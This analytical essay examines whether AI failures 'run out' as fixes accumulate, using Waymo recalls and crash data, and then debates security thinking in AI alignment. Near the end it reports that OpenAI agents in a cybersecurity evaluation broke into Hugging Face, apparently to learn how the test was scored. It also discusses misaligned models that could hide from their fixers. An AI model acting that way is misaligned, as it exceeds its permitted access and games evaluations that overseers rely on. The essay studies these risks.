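On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query, which covers 2,895 vehicles and examines whether the fix was adequate. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The total is hidden in the public notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). If it includes the 14 violations that Austin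 recorded before Waymo's letter, at least 15 must have come after the fix. At most ten of those can be among the 24 that Austin had counted by mid-January, so at least five happened later or in other cities.

The fix may still have helped, even though most of the violations came after it. The fault had been on the road for about two months when Waymo finished removing it, whereas the period afterwards was much longer and the fleet was growing. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports Waymo's statement that it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but those eight months include the summer holidays, and violations that no camera or police officer catches don't lead to citations. Most likely, the November update removed the fault it was aimed at, and Waymo needed several more months to deal with the others.

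### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's record in freeway construction zones is worse. The table combines the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with press reports on a later recall.

| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | 6 | Restricted freeway driving until cars had better information about closures |
| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, then recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software |
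| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped all freeway driving |

In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into scheduled construction zones. This was mainly a failure of perception, in a setting that had changed since the cars last drove there. In the Bay Area, cars drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

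Waymo's cars already had the June remedy when the autumn incidents happened, so those incidents can count against it. Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation by 29 June, three months before the first of the incidents. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo also arranged for remote workers to help more if a car entered a zone anyway.

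The June remedy is harder to judge because the recall named only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, while the autumn incidents also involved the sixth, and because the eight incidents up to 6 November were in closed lanes that may not have been in construction zones. But the three on 9 November were in lanes closed for construction and marked with cones, just like those in May. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the official description of the autumn defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid closed lane[s]". This is so close to the June description that the remedy must have been at least incomplete. The phrase covers both perception and priorities, so it is impossible to tell from it whether exactly the same fault survived or a similar one replaced it.

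The 6 November update had the narrower aim of reducing how often cars came near closed lanes, but it failed within three days.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesperson cites three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, apparently the incident of 9 November, and says this happened after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates an effective correction. Waymo soon suspended freeway driving everywhere else too. It had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

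The 13 spring incidents also clustered on only three days, probably because cars with the same software tend to respond to the same closure in the same way. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next usually doesn't, but a fleet of identical cars can repeat the mistake until someone notices, so the 13 incidents may reflect only two or three faults. Shared software also helps with repairs. Waymo updated its entire fleet in about two weeks in both November 2025 and June 2026. Human drivers, who are corrected through individual citations, improve more slowly. Illegal passes of Austin school buses have fallen by roughly 30% to 40% since the city put cameras on the buses in 2024.

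### When two sensible rules conflict

In both the school-bus case and the Bay Area case, the cars acted on a reasonable aim at the wrong moment. A car should get out of a bus's way unless children are crossing, and steer around a hazard unless that takes it into a lane where people are working. A developer can correct each conflict by deciding which aim comes first.

A car whose software weighs 20 considerations against each other has 190 pairs that could conflict, and which one should take priority in a pair may depend on the circumstances. Most pairs will never cause trouble, but the August 2025 update shows that a pair that had worked well can start causing failures after a change to something else. This makes it hard to rule out failures by checking every pair once.

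Waymo's filings describe what the cars did without separating the learned parts of the software from the parts engineers wrote by hand. They are good evidence about how often fixes last in a system built around trained models, but they don't show whether the learned parts are the ones that are hard to fix.

### Floods and hand signals

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. The car's perception worked, but it either lacked a rule that made it stop or gave that rule too little weight.

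The same day, Waymo narrowed its operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when they were likely to flood. It recalled 3,791 vehicles in May, with this restriction as an interim remedy. NHTSA replied that the final remedy was still under development and asked for an amended report. The restriction can prevent failures right away, but only where someone correctly predicts a flood, and it doesn't change how the car responds to deep water.

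Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one concerns the closed freeway lanes. Waymo has no final remedy for that problem and is keeping its cars off freeways for now. The other recall concerns cars that didn't stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand. Waymo updated the software for that problem before it filed the recall, but a few weeks is too short to tell whether the fix will last.

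Hand signals are a hard case because they override the usual rules. A green light normally means go, but not when an officer in the junction is holding up a hand. Traffic breaks, in which police cars weave slowly across a freeway to hold back everyone behind them, also override the usual rules. The day after the three cars entered the coned lanes, another Waymo car tried to get past a traffic break and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. The June update had improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and traffic breaks can happen anywhere.

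Waymo calls its recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology as it takes on more complex driving, and argues that its cars make roads safer overall by avoiding crashes that people cause. It reports no collisions in the school-bus incidents and no collisions or injuries in the autumn closed-lane incidents. That is partly because a car that wrongly passes a bus still has working systems for avoiding people, which makes breaking a traffic rule much less dangerous than it would be in a car that could not detect its surroundings. Those systems don't prevent every collision, and NHTSA opened a separate inquiry in January 2026 after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

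### Repairs that seem to have lasted

Press reports are a poor source of evidence for successful repairs because failures that stop happening rarely make the news. The list of recalls is a little better. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the June 2026 recall as Waymo's sixth. The earlier ones concerned towed vehicles, utility poles, chains and gates, school buses, and floods. Waymo has had to file twice on only one subject, closed freeway lanes. School buses are the only other subject on which NHTSA is known to be investigating whether a recall remedy worked.

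The fix for collisions with chains and gates is a promising example. NHTSA began looking into Waymo collisions in May 2024. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, the defect affected software from before a release of 7 November 2024, so the cars had the repair for two years before the latest recalls. In autumn 2025 Waymo was driving two million miles a week, or about 100 million a year, a distance over which its cars would meet many chains and gates. If the old fault were still causing collisions at close to its former rate, there would probably have been a second recall. There hasn't been one, but that doesn't rule out occasional collisions, because a company doesn't file a new recall for every incident.

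This repair might last longer than the one for closed lanes because a chain across a driveway is a solid object that a car should never drive into. Once the software detects chains reliably, it can respond the same way everywhere. A closed lane may look like an open one with a few cones beside it, and whether a car can enter depends on what the road crew intends that night. Crews also place cones differently from site to site, and officers' hand signals vary too. With so few cases this is only a guess, but it fits the record so far. After repairs involving solid objects, there are no known recurrences, while repairs involving temporary human arrangements have had trouble.

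Hogan similarly describes driving as social behaviour in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. He asks what a robotaxi should do if it loses sight of the person directing traffic, if that person isn't a police officer, or if a detour leads onto a freeway where it may not drive. He thinks there are a million more such questions but is optimistic that Waymo will solve them as they come, "recall by recall".

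That would be the depletion argument applied to traffic, and the school-bus case gives it some support if the citations have stopped. But eight recalls in less than three years is too slow a pace for settling a million questions one at a time. For Hogan's optimism to prove right, each repair also has to work in situations nobody has reported yet, and the June remedy did not reliably work even for the next row of cones.

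## Whether robotaxi failure rates fall as miles accumulate

Even if a repair for trouble with closed lanes doesn't hold, Waymo could fix enough other faults for its cars to fail less often per mile. If the depletion argument is right, that rate should fall. Outsiders can check this for robotaxis because some companies publish how far their cars drive. Researchers have counted disengagements, in which a car switches from automated to human driving during a road test, and crashes of cars with nobody at the wheel.

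### Fitting a curve to failures per mile

A reliability growth model is a formula for how the failure rate changes with use. One common choice, the Musa–Okumoto model, is

rate(t) = a / (1 + a·t/k)

where t is the number of miles so far, a is the starting rate, and k controls how slowly the rate falls. For large t this is practically k/t, the law for programs whose faults have very different rates. If a is one failure per 1,000 miles and k is 100, the rate halves in the first 100,000 miles but takes 900,000 miles to fall to a tenth. The rival Goel–Okumoto model assumes a limited number of faults that are all equally likely to cause a failure, so its rate falls exponentially.

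Researchers fit a model by choosing the values of a and k that make the recorded failures most probable. They can then extend the curve to forecast the next failure. Some studies use calendar time for t instead of miles, but they still divide failures by miles.

### Waymo's disengagements over 51 months

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied these methods to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported to California over 51 months. The reports gave only monthly totals, so the researchers placed each month's disengagements at random points among that month's miles, and repeated this to see whether the placement mattered. The software they used fits eight growth models and, after each disengagement, forecasts the distance to the next one.

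They checked each model's forecasts against what happened rather than trusting any model in advance. If a model gives a 30% chance that the next disengagement will come within 2,000 miles, it should come that soon in about 30% of such cases. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Goel–Okumoto tended to be too optimistic, while Musa–Okumoto's percentages were the most accurate. One would expect this if the cars' faults, like those in large programs, caused failures at widely varying rates.

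Zhao and colleagues then used each model's past errors to correct its later forecasts. The corrected forecasts agreed much more closely, and by the end of the data, the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

They recommend such forecasts for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe. The most important forecast for safety is the one made just after the latest software update, but if that update made the car much worse, the curve will not reflect it until the next failure.

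### Four companies and a trend that disappeared

From December 2017, California's data included the date of each disengagement. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, analysed the next two years of data for Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox, which together reported 479 disengagements in about 4.3 million miles. In their best-fitting standard models, Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Cruise's from 0.2 to 0.05. Pony AI's fell from 10 to 0.1, and Zoox's stayed at about 0.6. They concluded that reliability was improving overall.

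Pony AI's hundredfold improvement is less impressive than it looks because the starting rate is very uncertain. All of the company's disengagements in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little.

In September 2026, Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same 479 disengagements, using files from the public collection that Zheng and colleagues had set up. They added up each company's disengagements by month and fitted

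expected disengagements in month t = miles that month × e^(α + βt)

The failure rate per mile changes by a factor of e^β each month, so a factor below 1 means improvement. The last two columns of the table show the estimates extended over two years.

| Company | Disengagements | Monthly multiplier | Change over two years at that pace | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.979 | −40% | −72% to +28% |
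| Cruise | 154 | 0.930 | −82% | −90% to −69% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.864 | −97% | over −99% to −78% |
| Zoox | 58 | 1.008 | +21% | −59% to +257% |

Cruise's and Pony AI's failure rates fell by more than chance can easily explain. Waymo's apparent improvement disappeared when Pan and colleagues corrected for its uneven monthly data.

The Poisson model, the simplest model of random events, assumes that disengagements happen independently at a rate given entirely by the fitted curve. The variance of a monthly count then equals its average. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month, so under this model its counts would typically differ from the curve by about three. Their actual variance around the curve was 2.03 times what the model predicts, so they typically differed by more than four. Changes in routes or in the fleet could have caused the extra variation.

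When months vary that much, a run of good ones at the end is weaker evidence of a trend. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied each slope's standard error by the square root of the excess, a factor of about 1.4 for Waymo. This moved Waymo's slope, β = −0.021, from 1.9 standard errors below zero, close to the usual significance threshold of about 2, to 1.3. Waymo may still have improved a lot, since the range includes a fall of 72%, but the data are also consistent with no change.

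### What a disengagement measures

These data end in November 2019, before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public, and the software has changed greatly since then.

Disengagement counts also don't measure safety. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that a nervous test driver may take over from a car that was about to do the right thing, while a dangerous moment may pass unnoticed. As the software improves, test drivers may trust it more and watch it less closely, so disengagements could become rarer even if dangerous situations did not. Publishing the figures also gives companies a reason to reduce disengagements even when doing so doesn't make the cars safer.

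Cruise had the clearest improvement of the four companies, and it had far more data than Pony AI. Four years later, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, in a kind of situation its test drivers may never have encountered.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

Most published crash research only compares robotaxis with human drivers. Whether robotaxis are running out of failures is a separate question, because a fleet could stay five times safer than human drivers without ever improving.

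Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the same areas would have had 3.77 per million miles, so its cars had 82% fewer. Its cars had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the estimated 58 for human drivers over the same distance.

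Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two cars whose miles are both in the total. It then raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, a comparison that doesn't require an estimate of unreported injuries.

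The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, did its own study of robotaxi crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers used the reports that robotaxi companies must send to the federal government and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% qualified. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes for Waymo in about 50 million driverless miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, that is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06. The reduction for injury crashes was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

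The results by city were more mixed. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two measures cover different kinds of crash, and Waymo gives extra weight to busy areas, which may widen the gap by raising the human rate used for comparison.

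IIHS also criticises the federal reporting system for requiring companies to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but nobody can calculate its competitors' crash rates without similar figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, an October 2026 study of automated driving systems (ADS), avoids the problem by comparing driverless cars' mix of crash types with that of human drivers. It can therefore cover every company that files reports, but it doesn't measure crash rates.

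Other critics question how far Waymo's results extend. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who note that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison group also includes drunk and tired drivers, so a sober, attentive person would be harder to beat. Even with these limits, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the city streets where they operate.

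### The RAND calculation

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they take far more driving to measure. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers do. Zhao and colleagues explain and extend this calculation.

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car's chance of a fatality is p per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is very nearly e^(−pn), as with the label printer's rare fault. With p at the human rate, this chance falls to 5% when

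n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p ≈ 275 million miles

A car more dangerous than human drivers would therefore have less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a fatality, which is what it means to show human-level risk with 95% confidence.

Waymo was less than 4 million miles short of this distance at the end of June 2026. Its cars had been driving nearly 4 million miles a week, so they probably passed it in early July. But the calculation assumes no fatalities, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo's data hub doesn't list fatal crashes separately, and Waymo says it has not driven enough for a statistically meaningful comparison.

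Kalra and Paddock also considered a fleet that does have fatal crashes. Its makers would need about 5 billion miles to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers, which would take about 25 years at Waymo's pace in spring 2026.

The 1.09 figure is a national average that includes freeways and country roads, which are missing from Waymo's crash statistics. If human drivers on the city streets where Waymo operates have half the national death rate, the required distance doubles to 550 million miles.

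Software changes are a more fundamental problem, because the calculation assumes that the car stays the same over all the miles. If Waymo replaced its software every six weeks, each version would drive about 23 million miles, less than a tenth of the distance required. Miles driven by earlier versions are evidence of the new version's safety only to the extent that the new version is no worse.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how confident an assessor can be in a car's safety after road testing, assuming the worst case consistent with the assessor's prior beliefs. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any road tests, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. After 69 million fatality-free miles, the assessor can be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. That confidence may not carry over when the company updates the software.

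- If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles.
- If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million.
- If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs another 170 million.

The same figures apply when a car moves to a new city. It would be hard to justify certainty about Waymo, because its August 2025 update led cars to drive past stopped school buses.

Simulation can make up for some of the missing miles. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This supports the view that the cars would prevent many deaths, although it can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only an automated car would cause.

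### Whether the crash rate is falling

Comparing the crash rates of successive software versions on the same streets would test whether failures are running out. Waymo doesn't publish this comparison. It pools data from all its releases, saying that smaller groups of miles would contain too few crashes for reliable statistics.

The pooled crash rate has hardly changed relative to that of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites an injury-crash rate 80% lower than humans' over 7.1 million driverless miles. Waymo later reported a rate 82% lower at around 170 million miles, and again at 220 million and 271 million. If all these crashes came from software faults that followed the k/t law, even the pooled rate should have fallen several-fold relative to the human rate, but there is no sign of this. The test is rough, because Waymo changed its method of comparison and kept adding unfamiliar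 streets.

A pooled figure responds slowly to recent changes. Each release gives running totals, so subtracting Waymo's totals through March 2026 from those through June gives the results for April through June alone, provided Waymo did not revise the earlier counts.

| Area | Injury crashes per million miles, through March 2026 | Injury crashes, April to June | Million miles, April to June | Injury crashes per million miles, April to June |
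|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.57 | 6 | 11.6 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 0.70 | 8 | 15.3 | 0.52 |
| Los Angeles | 0.91 | 11 | 15.3 | 0.72 |
| Austin | 0.70 | 0 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 0.93 | 2 | 3.2 | 0.62 |
| All five | 0.71 | 27 | 50.7 | 0.53 |

The rate was lower in all five areas and a quarter lower overall. This drop may not all be reliability growth, because the estimated human rate was also lower for the new miles, at about 3.2 per million instead of 3.9. In the Bay Area, the human rate was a little over 4 instead of 7.25, presumably because Waymo's cars had spread to quieter streets.

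Waymo had 27 injury crashes in those three months, compared with the roughly 29 it would have had if its crash rate relative to human drivers had stayed the same. These numbers are too small to show whether that relative rate improved or worsened by as much as a third.

Comparing cities doesn't show whether the failure rate falls as miles accumulate either, because the streets differ and a new city gets software that already includes fixes from older ones. Waymo has driven more than four times as far in Phoenix as in Austin, yet its rate through June was slightly higher in Phoenix, at 0.56 compared with 0.52.

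*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that automated vehicles across the US industry had 9.4 incidents involving injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Some of this drop may reflect a change in reporting rules, because in 2025 the government stopped requiring companies to report many minor scrapes. The mileage is also partly interpolated, which makes the rates less certain.

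*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses California mileage from 2020 to 2024 and estimates that the incident rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, a decline that is not statistically significant. Over five years, that would add up to 1.4 per million miles, nearly as much as the average rate of 1.67, so the study could have missed a very large improvement.

Even with perfect data, crash rates would be an imprecise measure of Waymo's failures, because other drivers hit its cars. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and for 15 of the latest 27. Smart Cities Dive reports that, compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often but were hit from behind only 40% less often. The other vehicle therefore probably hit the Waymo in most of these collisions. Software updates might prevent some of them by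 making the Waymo brake more smoothly, but they can't make the drivers behind it more attentive.

Suppose other drivers' mistakes cause half of Waymo's injury crashes and Waymo's own failures cause the rest. If Waymo eliminated half of its own failures, its injury crash rate would fall by only a quarter. Its failures could therefore be running out quickly while its total crash rate changed little.

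The opposite could also happen, because many failures never become crashes. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury statistics. The cars that drove into closed freeway lanes are also missing from them, because no one was injured and the statistics exclude freeways. A direct test of whether such failures are running out would require counts of how many stopped buses or closed lanes each software version met and how many it handled wrongly.

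## Whether the absence of an attacker is good news

Failures under natural distribution shift have no attacker behind them; nobody set out the cones near Burlingame to fool a Waymo, for example. How reassuring the absence of an attacker is depends partly on a wider dispute about whether AI developers should think like computer security experts.

### The case for security thinking

In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants. His friend was surprised that a company would mail ants. Schneier was more interested that the company would mail live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card. People who think this way look at a working system and ask how someone could make it fail.

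Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks AI developers need this habit. His fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) describes a hypothetical program with about 10^2,400 possible inputs, of which 10^100 make it misbehave. Even at a billion inputs a second, ordinary use would almost certainly not trigger the flaw before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may be able to trigger it deliberately.

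Yudkowsky writes of attackers, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Anything that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers didn't anticipate. A capable AI system, like an attacker, searches for plans that achieve its goal, so its developers could face the same problem as security experts even if nobody is attacking.

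The dialogue distinguishes blocking the attacks one can imagine from removing the assumptions that safety depends on. Encrypting a password file and hiding the key may fail because a thief may find the key too. It is better to store only a scrambled version of each password that the computer itself can't unscramble. Yudkowsky would like AI systems to follow the same principle. For example, an AI that discovers a new ability should wait until a person approves its use, so that safety doesn't depend on someone noticing the danger and pressing a stop button in time.

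### Pope's objection and the replies

In 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope objected that most kinds of work aren't like computer security, and that machine learning is especially unlike it. Machine learning tolerates changes that would ruin a cryptographic system. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of some networks with little loss of performance, and can often double a model's size without breaking it.

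Pope mainly argues that there is usually no clever opponent looking for flaws in a training method. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that get through. A training method that produces a model with good values 99% of the time doesn't get worse in this way, because the mathematics of training doesn't change in response to it. But Pope accepts that users do attack finished models.

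He also denies that a model has to withstand every possible input to count as aligned. Extreme pain or exhaustion could make any person behave badly, but that doesn't mean everyone has bad values. He thinks the important thing is whether a person or a model moves towards such conditions or avoids them.

In the discussion of Pope's post, one critic argued that security differs from ordinary programming because something is "thinking back", and that in AI the product itself does this. Pope answered that the laws of training don't think back but a misaligned model would, and he agreed that security thinking would be appropriate in that case. The critic agreed that training is neutral and described it as a search for a program that scores well on the chosen examples.

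Their remaining disagreement is about how often that search produces a misaligned model. The critic thinks most choices of examples and scoring rule would produce one, so developers need security thinking when they make those choices. Pope thinks large language models have made the problem much easier, because they learn a lot about how people generalise before anyone trains them for a particular job. (He also thought the security mindset would be a terrible guide to raising children. The critic, who lived with three small ones, suggested he look into childproofing.)

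Pope says explicitly that both sides would rather avoid creating a hostile AI than try to contain one, and that Yudkowsky just thinks avoiding it is much harder. Given this shared aim, the 1% of failures in Pope's example are more serious than they look. If one of them produces a capable model that works against its developers, training has accidentally created an attacker. Unlike an ordinary bug, that model might hide from the people trying to fix it. So even if training never needs to withstand an attack, it may need a very low failure rate.

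### What gets easier without an attacker

Without an attacker, developers tend to find the common faults first and can estimate the failure rate from a random sample of use. *Paranoia is a Virtue*, part of a guide to writing secure programs, points out that a user who stumbles on a rare error will usually avoid using the program that way again, whereas an attacker will try to cause it. The harm from a natural fault can therefore fall before anyone fixes it, but users have to notice the error first, and hospital staff may not know that a case of pneumonia was missed.

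For many uses, good average performance is enough if nobody is attacking the system. Suppose an online shop's assistant saves $3 per request and mishandles one request in 500, at a cost of $40 each time. The mistakes cost an average of 8 cents per request, so the shop should use the assistant without waiting for it to become perfect. But if attackers found a wording that reliably got them an undeserved $40 refund, the old average would no longer predict the shop's losses.

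However, the average has to include rare, very costly failures. If one request in 10 million leads to a loss of $50 million, such failures cost $5 per request on average, more than the assistant saves. After a million requests, there is a 90% chance that no such loss has happened, in which case the shop's accounts would show a saving of about $2.92 per request.

The hopeful view is therefore strongest where no single failure can do enormous damage. Waymo's cars are a fairly good example. They still mishandle closed lanes, but they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and a crash usually harms only a few people.

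### Defences that stop only attackers

A business could keep its label printer off the internet and let only two trusted employees type in names. The missing length check would then be almost useless to an attacker, even though nobody had fixed it. But the printer would still spoil every label on 29 February.

Many security measures keep hostile people away from a fault, or make an attack risky or expensive. An AI company can close the account of a user who keeps trying to get dangerous instructions, but it can't use a measure like that when snow covers a stop sign. The people who run into natural faults are mostly the people the system is supposed to serve, so keeping them out would defeat its purpose. Developers instead have to improve the system, restrict where it runs or limit the damage it can do.

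### One thousand copies

Every copy of the label printer in a chain of shops has the same two bugs. Long names turn up at different times in different shops, so the missing length check rarely stops two printers at once, but the leap-day fault spoils the labels in every shop on the same day.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. The copies might fail independently, or they might fail only when something makes them all fail at once.

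| | Independent failures | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day with no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that more than 20 copies fail in a day | less than 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail in a day | 1 in 10^3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If the company has enough staff to take over from 20 failed copies, independent failures will practically never overwhelm it, but a shared failure will do so about once every 2.7 years. A shared failure is also harder to anticipate, because there is a 69% chance that a year passes without any failures.

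Even if only 1% of each copy's risk comes from a shared trigger, all 1,000 will fail together about once in 270 years. That may be acceptable for a shop but not for a power grid. Anyone who assumed the copies fail independently would put the chance at practically zero.

The same mistake can make backups look safer than they are. In MIRI's dialogue, a programmer considers hiding seven encryption keys in seven places. If a thief had an independent 10% chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be 1 in 10 million. But a thief who can read two of the keys has probably found a way to read the whole disk, including the other five.

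Pope suggests training several models separately and having them check one another. This doesn't help when the mistakes share a cause, such as a flaw in training data used by all the models. A majority vote over several runs of one model has the same limitation. Separately trained models can at least make different mistakes, as D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers did. Exact copies of one model lack even that variety because they have the same weights.

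A shared fault still needs a shared trigger to make every copy fail at once. An odd request from one customer affects one copy, but a new law or an epidemic can change the inputs to all of them in the same week. Attackers can also coordinate, so natural shift isn't the only possible shared trigger.

This limits a hope that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expresses in an essay on whether AI systems with strange motivations can be safe. He expects that if some copies go badly wrong on especially weird inputs, people will be able to use the great majority of the others to help deal with them. That is reasonable when the weird inputs reach only a few copies, but much less reassuring when all the copies face the same new conditions.

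### When the model does the searching

An AI agent's own search for good actions may also lead it to rare flaws. Suppose a planning program scores each plan it considers and chooses the one with the highest score. Its scores are accurate except for one plan in a million, which is harmful but scores higher than any good plan.

| Plans considered | Chance of choosing a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
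| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The scores are equally accurate in every row. Testers who checked a thousand random plans would probably find nothing wrong, but a program that considers ten million is almost certain to choose a harmful one. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Optimization* describes more generally how an optimizer can make initially unlikely outcomes more likely, including extreme actions that score highly.

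Even a very accurate network can have flaws that a search can find. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* discusses a network that learned to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. The network was right virtually all the time, but it still misclassified some points on the spheres themselves. A search can therefore sometimes find errors within the kind of data the network was trained on.

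But a search often does lead somewhere unfamiliar. Suppose a courier firm asks a program to choose its drivers' hours to maximize deliveries, assuming ten parcels per hour worked. The program will choose the longest shifts it can, because the score doesn't depend on how tired the drivers are. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme. For the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of the choices and the limits are straight lines, they cite a theorem that the best available score occurs at a corner of the permitted region.

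They add that a more capable AI has more options, including ones it invents, so a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations radically unlike those in its training. If they are right, a system could cause much of its own distribution shift, and the shift would grow as the system improved. Developers then could not count on seeing the same situations often enough to fix the common faults.

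But the planning example assumes that an agent considers plans indiscriminately and trusts its scores completely, and a capable agent may do neither. People planning a holiday start from trips they have enjoyed, rather than searching every possible itinerary for the one that would impress them most, and they become suspicious if an offer looks too good. An agent could learn similar habits and would then avoid the inputs that mislead it, as Pope hopes. Whether training reliably produces such habits is an empirical question, and the absence of an attacker doesn't settle it.

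Training with rewards also searches for behaviour that scores well, whether or not the finished model plans this way. OpenAI's models began to mention goblins because a reward for one style of writing happened to favour such mentions. More seriously, in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

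### Using a value as a filter

Carlsmith thinks the danger depends on what a model does with its imperfect values. He compares recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph with producing the most cat-like image possible. A slightly wrong idea of a cat may be enough to recognise one, but a search for the most cat-like image will tend to find the places where the idea is wrong.

He would like AI systems to use values such as honesty to rule out actions, much as a classifier rules out pictures that aren't cats. Suppose one model has learned honesty and another has learned "schmonesty", which produced the same behaviour as honesty throughout training but differs from it in some cases. The second model may still behave honestly in the new situations it meets. Similarly, two honest people can disagree about what counts as honest in far-fetched examples and still tell the truth at work.

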